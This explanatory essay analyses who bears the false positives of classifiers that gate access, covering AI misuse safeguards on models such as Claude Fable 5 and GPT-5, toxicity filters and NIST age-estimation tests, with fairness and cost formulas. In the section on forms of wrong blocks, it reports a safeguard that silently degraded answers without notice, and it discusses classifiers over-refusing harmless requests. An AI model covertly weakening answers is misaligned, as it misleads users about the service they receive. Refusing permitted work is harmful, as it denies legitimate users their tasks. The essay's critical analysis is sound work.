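# Who bears the false positives of classifiers used as safety gates

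## What a false positive is when a classifier controls access

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, and companies increasingly use classifiers to control access to their services. Adult sites estimate a visitor's age from a photograph, news sites score readers' comments before publishing them, and AI companies scan requests to their strongest models. These programs all sometimes stop someone they should have let through. In June 2026, for example, a safety classifier on Anthropic's new AI model Claude Fable 5 switched a disease-modelling scientist's session to an older model when he had typed only "hello!", according to Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*.

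When a classifier controls access, a false positive is a wrong flag that denies someone access. The person denied access is harmed, and the company running the classifier may never find out, because its logs record that the classifier flagged something but not whether the flag was right.

### How a gate works

A gate is a point where an automated decision lets a person or request through, blocks it, or sends it to a lesser service. A model called a gating classifier gives each input, such as a face, a comment, or a question, a score. The gate acts when the score reaches a threshold that the operator has chosen.

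Comment moderation is a simple case. Coral's *Toxic Comments*, an older guide to comment software for news sites, gives the default threshold as an estimated 0.8 probability that a comment is toxic. A reader whose comment scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, the software holds it until a human moderator accepts or rejects it.

The classifier often checks more than the person expects. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. So a person can trigger the gate with text that somebody else wrote.

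Access can also depend on the scores of several requests. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a system that grades requests to GPT-5 by risk and monitors each customer's account for repeated high grades. These trigger an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

### Three kinds of gate

Facial age estimation starts from a photograph or a short video. Developers train the software on pictures of people whose ages they know, and it then estimates a person's age from the pixels of a new picture. It does not need to identify the person, and the operator can delete the picture afterwards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology says such software could control who buys alcohol or views mature content online. Because the estimates are rough, operators usually set a challenge age well above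 the legal limit, commonly 25 for a limit of 18, and ask anyone who appears younger than the challenge age for a second check.

Toxicity and content filters score text, and the best-known scorer is Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one "that is likely to make someone leave a discussion". The score therefore predicts how other people will react, and it depends on whose reactions the model learned from. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run only until 31 December 2026. Sites that built a gate on it must replace the classifier, and any error figures they had for Perspective will not apply to the replacement.

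Misuse classifiers guard AI models that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. These smaller AI systems monitor the conversation and intervene when a request or the model's answer looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company writes rules for what its biology classifier should and should not catch, produces training examples from those rules and trains the classifier on them. The company also blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but blocks more harmless ones.

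Every gate faces that trade-off, and the clearest figures come from age estimators. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports NIST's tests of six algorithms on photographs from US immigration offices. With the algorithm from the British company Yoti, raising the challenge age from 22 to 31 cut the share of under-18s who passed from 6.9% to 0.3%, but raised the share of adults facing a further check from 4.7% to 19.9%. (Both are weighted averages. The first gives older teenagers more weight, on the assumption that they are more likely to try; the second weights every age from 18 to 71 equally.) An operator can choose which error to reduce by moving a given classifier's threshold, but cannot reduce both that way.

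### Counting the mistakes

Suppose an AI company receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The numbers are invented, but harmful requests could easily be this rare.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |
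| All requests | about 5,099 | about 994,901 | 1,000,000 |

The 5,000 harmless requests in the "flagged" column are the false positives, and the single harmful request that passed is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that the gate blocks or flags, here 5,000 out of 999,900, or 0.5%. The false share of flags is the share of flagged cases that are legitimate, here 5,000 out of 5,099, or about 98%. The base rate is the share of all cases that should be blocked, here one in 10,000.

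The classifier therefore flags one harmless request in 200, and 98 of every 100 requests it flags are harmless. The first figure is an honest user's chance of being stopped on a given request, and the second is the chance that someone who has been stopped is honest. An operator can make its gate look very good by publishing only the first.

The base rate does most of the work here. Write *b* for the base rate, *f* for the false positive rate and *c* for the share of harmful cases caught, and the sum is:

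false share of flags = *f* × (1 − *b*) ÷ [*f* × (1 − *b*) + *c* × *b*]

If the same classifier screened a comment section where one comment in a hundred breaks the rules, the false share would fall from 98% to 33%. The company receives so few harmful requests that even a classifier that caught all 100 would still have a false share of 98%. To lower that share to 50%, the company would have to cut the false positive rate about fiftyfold, to roughly one harmless request in 10,000.

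The classifier is still useful, because about one in 52 flagged requests is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 of all requests. That is a decent reason to review a flagged request, but not to close somebody's account. Whether 5,000 wrong blocks are too many depends on how much harm each one does and on what the harmful requests would have led to. Anthropic blocked nearly all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, arguing that misuse in that field could be catastrophic. If a missed request could do enough damage, preventing it can justify a great many false positives. Those false positives still affect real people, and an average rate can hide that some groups are wrongly blocked far more often than others.

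Published figures often fit none of these definitions. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, but Claburn pointed out that this leaves the false positive rate unknown. The figure includes both correct and incorrect flags, and it counts sessions, which may contain one request or a hundred. If real misuse is rare, nearly all the flagged sessions are innocent and the false positive rate per session is close to the published number, but the figure doesn't establish that misuse is rare.

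Whether a block counts as a false positive also depends on who decides that the request was harmless. Anthropic counts a false positive when the biology classifier fires on something outside the scope of its rules, and those rules deliberately cover "dual-use" work such as virology and drug design, which can serve either medicine or a weapon. If the classifier blocks a vaccine researcher's virology question, Anthropic therefore counts the block as correct. The policy can be defended because the classifier cannot check the researcher's credentials, but a person with a legitimate purpose has still lost access. Anyone auditing a gate should count such people, whether the classifier misclassified the request or the operator's rules deliberately covered it.

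### NIST uses the words the other way round

In age estimation, the standard terms are reversed. Hanaoka and colleagues call it a false positive when the software estimates that someone under the legal age is at or above the challenge age, which lets a minor in. They call it a false negative when the software estimates that an adult is below the challenge age. NIST still used this convention on its results pages in April 2026.

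Both usages are correct, because "positive" means only that the test found what it checks for. A misuse classifier checks for danger, so a positive result blocks access, whereas NIST's test checks whether people are old enough, so a positive result allows it.

"False positive" means different things in age estimation and content moderation. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that, in one round of NIST's results, an algorithm from the company Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate at a challenge age of 25, at 0.017. This is the rate at which minors pass the gate, but a reader used to content moderation would think the gate wrongly stops 1.7% of adults. In NIST's reports, the measure of how often adults are stopped is the false negative rate, or what Hanaoka and colleagues call "inconvenience", a weighted average of false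 negative rates over all adult ages.

They considered whether to discount adults younger than the challenge age, who might be said to expect a second check. They decided against it, reasoning that the challenge policy exists only because the technology is imperfect. That seems right, since a 19-year-old is legally entitled to enter and isn't responsible for the software's margin of error.

From here on, "false positive" means a person or request wrongly stopped, even where the original NIST table lists it as a "false negative".

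Another common measure in age estimation is the mean absolute error, which is the average gap in years between estimated and true age. For people aged 18 to 24, it ran from 2.3 to 5.1 years in the 2024 tests, depending on the algorithm and the set of photographs. It is a poor guide to who gets stopped because it ignores whether the estimate is too high or too low. At a gate with a challenge age of 25, a 27-year-old estimated to be 32 gets through, while the same person estimated to be 22 faces a second check, even though the error is five years in both cases.

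### The forms a wrong block takes

A wrong block can be a refusal, a fallback, a delay, a second check, an account restriction or a ban. These differ greatly in how much they harm the person affected and in whether that person learns that anything happened.

The mildest consequence of a false positive is usually a delay. OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs a further check, and then release it. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that the notice that appears does not in itself mean the company has found a violation. If the check does not clear the answer, the delay becomes a refusal. A refusal may also cost the user money. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has produced a word, including those its biology classifier stops, and says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

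In a fallback, a less capable model answers instead. On Fable 5, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that replied. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, which can set off the same classifier again because the original request is still in the conversation. The loss may be trivial for an everyday question, but someone who chose the stronger model because the weaker one couldn't do the job loses the capability they needed.

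A second check is another test, such as showing an identity document at an age gate or passing a moderator's review on a comment page. At the age gate, an adult who has the right document and doesn't mind showing it loses a few minutes, but for an adult without one, the check may amount to a refusal.

Account restrictions affect more than the request that triggered them. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose traffic looks suspicious may temporarily lose access to certain models, and OpenAI acknowledges that it may occasionally flag legitimate defensive work. If the customer has not given each user a separate identifier, the whole organisation may be cut off, including people who sent nothing suspicious. Customers who want access back before the seven-day period ends have to contact support. A ban is harder to reverse. OpenAI blocks an individual user's identifier when it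 is highly confident of a violation, and it states that it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", so a user blocked by mistake cannot regain access under that identifier.

Some safeguards restrict users without telling them. Fable 5 launched with one meant to stop people from using it to develop rival frontier models. It weakened answers without notice, for example by altering the prompt, rather than refusing. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called losing access in this "under the table fashion" appalling. Within days Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the safeguard visible, according to a statement to Wired quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI had a similar gap. A post in the forum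 thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes the company's plan to start notifying users of its coding tool when safety checks reroute them. Someone who gets a worse answer without a notice will probably blame the model or their own question and has no reason to appeal, so an operator that measures false positives by counting complaints will miss these cases.

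## Calculating how the burden falls on each group

An operator that knows only its gate's overall false positive rate can't tell which users the gate wrongly stops. Suppose an AI model receives 1,000,000 harmless requests in a month. General users send 950,000 of them, and the gate wrongly flags 0.1%, or 950. Specialists such as biologists send the other 50,000. Their ordinary work shares a vocabulary with weapons research, so the gate wrongly flags 5% of their requests, or 2,500. The overall false positive rate is only 0.345%, but the specialists get 72% of the wrong flags while sending 5% of the requests.

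These numbers are illustrative, but researchers do report a single pooled figure. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), a paper on using a language model to screen requests, defines the "utility" of the screen as the share of all benign inputs that pass. The gate above would score 99.7% on that measure, and would still score 99.4% if the specialists' false positive rate doubled.

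### From a rate to a burden

A group's burden is the total cost of its wrong blocks. To calculate it, count the legitimate cases that the group brings to the gate, which is its exposure. Multiply by the group's own false positive rate to get the number of wrong blocks, and multiply that by what a typical wrong block costs. Then add the further loss from blocks that nobody ever puts right:

burden = exposure × false positive rate × (cost per wrong block + share never put right × further loss from each)

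Suppose a general user loses 10 minutes rephrasing after a wrong flag, while a specialist loses 60 minutes moving a half-finished analysis to another tool. Specialists then bear 94% of the lost time. The gap widens if some people also give up for good.

| | General users | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 950,000 | 50,000 |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 5% |
| Wrong flags | 950 | 2,500 |
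| Time lost per flag | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Time lost to all flags | 158 hours | 2,500 hours |
| Flags never put right | 19 (2%) | 500 (20%) |
| Further loss from each of these | 30 minutes | 8 hours |
| Total burden | 168 hours | 6,500 hours |

Most of the specialists' burden comes from the 500 flags that nobody corrects. This part is also the hardest to measure, because people who give up rarely tell the operator.

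Time won't be the right unit for every gate. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) notes that a cost can be money, wasted time or the severity of an illness. He also warns against measuring costs from different starting points, a mistake he finds in a dataset of German loan applicants. The dataset's cost table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid and 0 to refusing someone who would have defaulted, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. An auditor of a gate would make a similar mistake by counting a researcher's lost afternoon twice, as a cost of the block and as a lost benefit of access.

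Each group's total should be reported with a figure per person. If there are 95,000 general users and 500 specialists, the average general user loses about six seconds a month and the average specialist loses 13 hours. If there were only five specialists, still losing 13 hours each, their total would be 65 hours, well below the general users' 168. An auditor who compared only the totals might then decide that the specialists were a minor problem.

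The choice of groups also matters, because "specialists" may include both ecologists whom the gate never stops and virologists whom it stops every day. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), a paper on the limits of fairness tests, cites a 2018 result by Kearns and colleagues that checking a few subgroups can miss unfairness to others.

### How repetition adds up

People who use a service often are more likely to be wrongly flagged at least once, even when the rate per request is low. If each harmless request has an independent chance *f* of a wrong flag, the chance of at least one in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance over 1,000 requests is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. At the specialists' rate of 5%, the chance exceeds 50% after only 14 requests.

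This matters most when a single flag has lasting effects, such as a ban or a mark against an account. An error rate that is tolerable when a gate delays an answer by a few seconds may be far too high when it closes accounts.

In practice, wrong flags cluster on the same people, because a gate usually stops someone over a lasting feature, such as their face, dialect or field of work. Suppose 1,000 people each send 1,000 harmless requests, and a gate wrongly flags 1,000 of the million requests. If the errors were independent, about 632 people would get at least one wrong flag. If the gate instead wrongly flagged 2% of the requests from 50 people and none from the other 950, the total would be the same, but those 50 people would get about 20 each. In a survey asking users whether the gate had ever wrongly stopped them, 5% would say yes if the errors were clustered and 63% if they were independent,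 so the clustered errors would look like the smaller problem. An auditor therefore needs to know how many wrong flags each person gets, as well as how many people get at least one.

Several operators can also wrongly stop the same person. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems erred independently. If two gates each wrongly stop 5% of people and err independently, both will stop 0.25% of people. If they stop the same 5%, the ratio is 20. On three datasets from fairness research, the paper found that training systems on shared data reliably concentrated failures on the same people, and that the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for racial groups. Building systems on the same pretrained model had mixed effects. None of these systems was an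 access gate, but gates built from similar data could plausibly behave the same way, in which case a person wrongly stopped by one service could not simply switch to another.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared algorithms exclude more people. They write mainly about hiring, where the number of jobs is fixed. If every firm ranks applicants identically, the runner-up at one firm gets the job at the next, and as many people end up without work as when each firm uses its own ranking. They concede that shared algorithms do exclude more people if firms hire everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, because an applicant then has a better chance with several different algorithms than with one. They find that assumption unrealistic for hiring, but it describes a gate exactly. An adult site or an AI company has no fixed number of places to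 fill, so when a gate wrongly stops somebody, nobody else gets in instead, and the worry about repeated exclusion is therefore stronger for gates than for jobs.

### Three fairness criteria that conflict

Once an auditor has error rates for each group, the obvious next step is to ask whether they are equal. Researchers have proposed several kinds of equality, and three of them matter most for a gate:

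- **Equal false positive rates:** the gate stops the same share of each group's legitimate cases.
- **Equal precision:** the same share of each group's flags is correct. Precision, which statisticians call positive predictive value or PPV, is 100% minus the false share of flags.
- **Equal miss rates:** the gate passes the same share of each group's harmful cases.

These measures came into public conflict over COMPAS, a tool that scores American criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined its scores in a Florida county. Among defendants who were not arrested again, the tool had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk, according to figures reproduced in *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020). The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups, and both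 sides' figures were broadly right.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with one line of algebra. Write *p* for a group's base rate, FPR for its false positive rate and FNR for its false negative rate, which is the miss rate. Then

FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

This formula rearranges the previous section's formula for the false share of flags. Counting requests in an example shows where it comes from. Suppose groups A and B each send 100,000 requests. One in 100 of group A's requests is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 of group B's. In both groups, the gate misses 10% of the harmful requests, and half of its flags are correct.

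| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 90 |
| Wrong flags | 900 | 90 |
| Harmless requests | 99,000 | 99,900 |
| False positive rate | 0.91% | 0.09% |

For group A the identity gives (0.01 ÷ 0.99) × (0.5 ÷ 0.5) × 0.9, or 0.91%. Group A contains more harmful requests, so the gate makes more correct flags there and, because precision is the same in both groups, more wrong flags too. An honest request from group A is ten times as likely to be stopped as one from group B. The operator could raise group B's false positive rate to 0.91% as well, but then only 9% of group B's flags would be correct. An imperfect gate cannot achieve all three equalities when the base rates differ. For the COMPAS data, Chouldechova gives base rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

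Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for systems that produce a probability instead of a yes or no. Their conditions are:

- **Calibration within groups:** among the members of each group who score 20%, about 20% really are positive cases, and so on for every score.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who are in fact negative cases get the same average score in each group.
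- **Balance for the positive class:** people who are in fact positive cases get the same average score in each group.

A system can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or it predicts perfectly, and it can roughly meet them only if one of these is roughly true. A developer can't avoid this limit by hiding group membership from the classifier. According to *The Pokémon Theorem*, when base rates differ, removing all group information from the data, both overall and among the positive and negative cases separately, also removes everything that helps to predict the outcome.

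### Which criterion suits a gate

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests choosing the fairness criterion based on what happens to the person. If a positive result only leads to a second look, equal miss rates may matter most. When a court decides whether to detain someone, equal false positive rates matter, because a false positive means jailing a person who would not have offended. A doctor who reads a score and applies one threshold to every patient needs the score to be calibrated.

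Some gates only delay a person briefly while another check runs. Others refuse a request or ban the user, and a false positive then takes something away from a person who did nothing wrong. For refusals and bans, equal false positive rates across groups are the natural standard to start from, and the case for that standard grows stronger the more a wrong block harms someone.

Long argues that false positive rates do not measure fairness at all. He imagines a teacher who grades two sections of a course and gets 80% of the B grades right in each. In Section 1, 20 students deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs, two of them wrongly, so 10% of the students who deserve an A get a B. In Section 2, 10 students deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 20 Bs, four of them wrongly, so 40% of the students who deserve an A get a B. One of those four complains that the grading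 is unfair to Section 2. Long agrees that the student's grade is wrong but sees no unfairness to the section, since a B is just as likely to be a mistake in Section 1.

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) shows that equalising false positive rates requires a different threshold for each group, so the gate would stop one person and admit another who poses the same risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, warn that this can harm members of every group, and they prefer to treat people of similar risk alike. The operator of a misuse gate would also have to know who belongs to which group, and anyone planning harm could claim to be a biologist.

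Long's argument is convincing only when the difference in base rates is large enough to explain the gap in false positive rates. The specialists from the start of this section have a false positive rate 50 times that of general users. If precision and miss rates are equal across the two groups, Chouldechova's identity implies that the odds of a request being harmful must also be about 50 times as high among specialists. If one general request in 10,000 is harmful, about one specialist request in 200 would have to be. An operator that attributes such a gap to base rates should have evidence that harmful requests are that much more common among its specialists.

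Suppose both groups send one harmful request for every 10,000 harmless ones. Even if the gate catches every harmful request, only 5 of the 2,505 flags on specialists are correct, or 0.2%, compared with 9% for general users. Specialists now have both a higher false positive rate and lower precision, and the impossibility results can't justify this disparity because the base rates are equal. The classifier most likely overstates the risk of specialists' requests. Even Long considers that unfair, because applying one threshold to inflated scores has the same effect as setting a stricter threshold for that group.

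Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that precision is relevant to what we should believe about a person with a given score, while fairness usually concerns how we treat people. She therefore compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups, and treats a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, but not as proof of it. It seems right to read unequal false positive rates at a gate the same way. Even someone who rejects equal false positive rates as a standard of fairness needs each group's rate to calculate the burden.

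### A group can bear both kinds of error

A group with many wrong blocks can also have many misses, despite the trade-off between the two errors, because a classifier can be less accurate for one group than for others.

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) gives an example of two groups with equal base rates but different error rates. Forty people each receive a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and twenty go to each of two rooms. An algorithm reads the labels and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%. In room A, twelve coins have a 75% chance of heads and eight have a 12.5% chance. In room B, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. If the coins land exactly as their labels suggest, each room gets ten heads and ten tails. The false positive rate is then 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the miss rate is 10% in room A and 40%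 in room B. Both rates are higher in room B because its coins' chances of heads are closer to 50%.

Hedden concludes that a perfectly fair algorithm can violate every common statistical criterion except calibration. In his example, though, he randomly assigns people with labelled coins to rooms, and the labels contain everything anyone could know about the coins. A gating classifier may do badly on a group simply because its developers collected too few examples from it, a problem they could fix. According to a reply to Hedden summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, his argument does not apply to most machine learning systems in use today.

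Classifiers can miss harmful requests more often in some languages than in others. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) ran several safety classifiers on 669,280 prompts that asked for misinformation, all of which should have been flagged. Guard-3-8B flagged fewer than 10% of the prompts in Igbo, a Nigerian language, while the rates for other languages often exceeded 30% to 50%. Igbo speakers thus get less protection from misinformation in Igbo. The same classifier might also flag more of their harmless requests, but the study did not test that. An age estimator that is inaccurate for one group may wrongly block more of that group's adults and let in more of its minors. An auditor who finds many wrong blocks on a group should therefore check the misses for that group before recommending a looser threshold, because the group may need a better classifier instead.

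### What a threshold implies about costs

For any given classifier, the operator still has to weigh wrong blocks against misses, and a standard result shows how. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, C_block the cost of blocking a harmless request and C_miss the cost of passing a harmful one. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_block. Passing is a mistake only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

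(1 − *p*) × C_block < *p* × C_miss

Moving the terms that contain *p* to one side gives C_block < *p* × (C_block + C_miss), and so the operator should block when

*p* > C_block ÷ (C_block + C_miss)

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives the same threshold and shows that any benefits of correct decisions can be included in the two costs.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from a false negative to the harm from a false positive. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) explains that a ratio of four to one means being willing to accept four false positives to avoid one false negative, which corresponds to a threshold of 20%. Experts in the same field can disagree widely about the ratio. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reports that clinicians from different countries chose thresholds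 from 5% to 40% for ADNEX, a tool that helps them decide whether a patient's tumour needs advanced surgery. A threshold of 5% means accepting up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, and a threshold of 40% means accepting up to three unnecessary operations for every two necessary ones.

The formula also works backwards, from an existing threshold to the relative harm it implies for each kind of error. Coral's default threshold of 0.8 for toxic comments makes sense if wrongly stopping a harmless comment is four times as bad as publishing a toxic one. Coral's developers may believe this, or they may have chosen 0.8 because it worked well in practice. Either way, an auditor can ask the operator to defend the ratio.

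Using a classifier's score to calculate expected costs only works if the score is a true probability. A classifier may rank requests correctly while scoring them all far too high, and then a score of 0.8 is of little use for estimating costs. Ling and Sheng address this by trying thresholds on past cases and keeping the one with the lowest total misclassification cost.

The harm from an error can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of a bank that screens card payments, wrongly refusing a payment costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance, while approving a fraudulent one costs its full value. The bank also gains $20 from stopping a fraud and 2% of each honest payment it approves. With these figures, it should refuse a $1,000 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 4%, but a $50 payment only when the chance exceeds about 23%. Similarly, if a wrong block harms a specialist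 six times as much as a general user, and a miss is equally harmful whichever user is involved, the threshold for blocking specialists should be higher. Long accepts that unequal harms can justify different thresholds, as do Corbett-Davies and Goel, but all three reject changing thresholds merely to equalise false positive rates.

### Who decides what a wrong block costs

The formula strongly supports blocking widely when a miss could be catastrophic. Ling and Sheng compare searching an innocent air passenger with missing a terrorist who carries a bomb, and few people would want to hold off on a search until a bomb was more likely than not. Anthropic's safety margin for requests that are probably harmless rests on similar reasoning.

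The invented gate in the previous section made about 50 wrong flags for each harmful request it caught. Blocking every flagged request is therefore worthwhile if one miss does more harm than about 50 wrong blocks. That condition is easy to meet if the harmful requests could help someone start an epidemic, but not if they would only produce rude poems.

C_miss has to be the average damage from a missed request, not the worst damage imaginable. Suppose the worst case is a $10 billion disaster, and one in a million missed requests would cause it. The expected cost of a miss is then $10,000. If a wrong block costs $20, the operator should block requests with more than a 0.2% chance of being harmful. Using the full $10 billion in the formula would lower that threshold to two in a billion, and the gate would block practically everything. A cautious operator may reasonably set the threshold below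 0.2%, since the formula assumes that a small chance of disaster is no worse than a certain loss of the same average size, and many people would disagree. The operator should still be able to give a rough estimate of the disaster's probability.

The deeper objection is that the people who bear C_block seldom help to set it. Corbett-Davies and Goel defend single thresholds partly on the grounds that in lending and criminal justice, harms and benefits often fall within the same community. A borrower gains from a loan and also suffers from a default. When that is true, and the harms and benefits are about the same for everyone, the threshold that is best overall is also best for each community. This defence is much weaker for a misuse gate, where biologists lose the hours while everybody shares the protection. The operator's interests differ from those of both groups. An attack traced to its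 model could ruin the company, but it loses almost nothing when a researcher loses an afternoon, so it has an incentive to set C_block too low. Corbett-Davies and Goel note a similar gap in banking, where the threshold that suits the bank may not be the best one for society.

Wrong blocks can cost the operator revenue if customers leave. This gives the operator a reason to reduce wrong blocks when the customers are large and have a good alternative. The incentive is weak when the blocked group is so small that its departure barely affects revenue, and almost absent when people don't know that a gate has stopped them.

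A better reply is that the victims of a missed attack also have no say, and there may be far more of them. Long raises the same difficulty about bail, where a court must weigh defendants' claims against everyone else's. This is a good reason not to let the blocked group choose the threshold alone, but it doesn't justify leaving out that group's losses, and the operator already has strong reasons to worry about attacks. Blocked users might exaggerate their losses when asked, but an auditor can check their answers against abandoned sessions and the time people take to finish a task elsewhere.

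Even a well-chosen threshold can repeatedly burden the same people. Hedden and Raghavan describe the philosopher Kathleen Creel's argument that people whom a system of shared algorithms repeatedly excludes could reasonably reject it if a feasible, cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. They are not persuaded in the case of hiring, but the test suits gates well because it draws attention to C_block itself. If a five-minute check could replace the hour that each wrong flag takes from the specialists in the first example, they would lose about 208 hours a month to flags instead of 2,500. Provided that the check stopped harmful requests as reliably as the block does, no more of them would get through.

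## Testing facial age estimation across groups

Operators rarely publish a false positive rate for each group of users. Facial age estimation is a partial exception, because NIST publishes error rates by age, sex and region of birth for dozens of algorithms. Its tables mostly cover minors who are wrongly let through, so readers have to calculate the share of adults a gate would wrongly stop.

### From a face to a decision

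An age gate usually runs several programs one after another. Bouchaud (2025), in *Technical Report*, traced them in AgeVerif, which the pornographic site Tukif uses to check visitors. The first program finds the face in the webcam picture, and the second locates landmarks such as the eyes and nose. AgeVerif then asks the visitor to turn their head from side to side, to show that a live person is present. A third program, a neural network, estimates an age from each frame, and AgeVerif takes the median. If the median is below the threshold, the visitor fails the check.

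A developer could instead train a classifier to predict directly whether a person is over 25. Hanaoka and colleagues found no evidence that this works better than estimating the person's age and comparing it with the threshold.

The way an algorithm compares its age estimate with the threshold also needs checking. The French company Unissey's algorithm returns ages in whole years, and its yes-or-no function passed only people with an estimated age above 25, when the test required 25 or above, so the real challenge age was 26. On photographs from immigration offices, 6.1% of boys aged 14 to 17 passed with this function, compared with 10.7% with the correct comparison. The stricter comparison also stops every adult whose estimated age is exactly 25.

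### What a challenge age does to an honest adult

Suppose an algorithm's errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean absolute error of 2.5 years. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the errors spread, is then about 3.1 years. The chance that the gate stops an adult is

chance of a stop = Φ((*T* − *a* − *b*) ÷ *σ*)

Here *T* is the threshold, *a* is the person's true age and *σ* is the standard deviation. The bias *b* is the algorithm's average error for the person's group, which is negative if the algorithm underestimates the group's ages. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. For a 22-year-old at a threshold of 18 with no bias, the value is (18 − 22) ÷ 3.13, or about −1.28, and the chance is 10%.

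| Person and threshold | Chance of a wrong stop, no bias | Chance if the algorithm reads her group 1.5 years too young |
|---|---|---|
| 22-year-old, threshold 18 | 10% | 21% |
| 22-year-old, threshold 25 | 83% | 92% |
| 30-year-old, threshold 25 | 5.5% | 13% |

The operator has a good reason not to use 18 as the threshold. With these errors and no bias, 37% of 17-year-olds would pass at 18, compared with about 0.5% at 25. But a challenge age of 25 also stops most adults under 25 and a few who are older.

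The bias more than doubles the 30-year-old's chance of being wrongly stopped, but it raises her group's mean absolute error, the usual headline measure, only from 2.5 to 2.8 years. Two groups can therefore have similar average errors but very different false positive rates.

Greater accuracy doesn't help everyone either. If the mean absolute error fell to 1.7 years with no bias, the 30-year-old's chance of being wrongly stopped at a challenge age of 25 would fall from 5.5% to about 1%. The 22-year-old's would rise from 83% to 92%, because a more accurate algorithm would more often correctly estimate that she is under 25. She benefits only if the operator uses the improvement to lower the challenge age.

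### How NIST runs its tests

NIST's evaluation has no end date. According to NIST, developers anywhere in the world can submit algorithms for free, at most once every four months. In mid-2026, NIST (2026) issued a report card for a new participant, the American company Bynn Intelligence.

The tests use photographs that government agencies had already collected. A report card that NIST (2026) issued in May for the German company Cognitec describes the four main sets:

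- **Visa photographs** come from US consular facilities in Mexico.
- **Mugshots** come from US police, who took them after arrests.
- **Application photographs** come from interviews at US immigration offices, with a plain background and no glasses.
- **Border photographs** come from webcams that immigration officers operate, and they often show a turned head or poor lighting.

The report cards give the mean absolute error, the share of estimates within a given number of years of the true age, and both error rates at various challenge ages. They also give a failure-to-process rate, the share of photographs that yield no estimate. An adult whose photograph yields no estimate cannot pass on their face alone, so an auditor should count each such failure as a wrong stop. In the August 2025 edition of NIST's full report, by Hanaoka and colleagues, most algorithms failed on almost none of the photographs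 of people aged 18 to 24. The highest failure rate was 4.3%, for an algorithm from the American company Jumio on border photographs.

That edition covers 33 algorithms, and the NIST figures below come from it unless another source is named. Newer algorithms may do better. Biometric Update reported in May 2026 that average errors and demographic disparities were falling among the latest submissions.

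### How many adults the algorithms stop

NIST's "inconvenience" measure is the obvious way to assess how often adults are wrongly stopped. At a challenge age of 25, it ranged from 3.6% to 14.4% on application photographs, which appears to be a large difference in quality.

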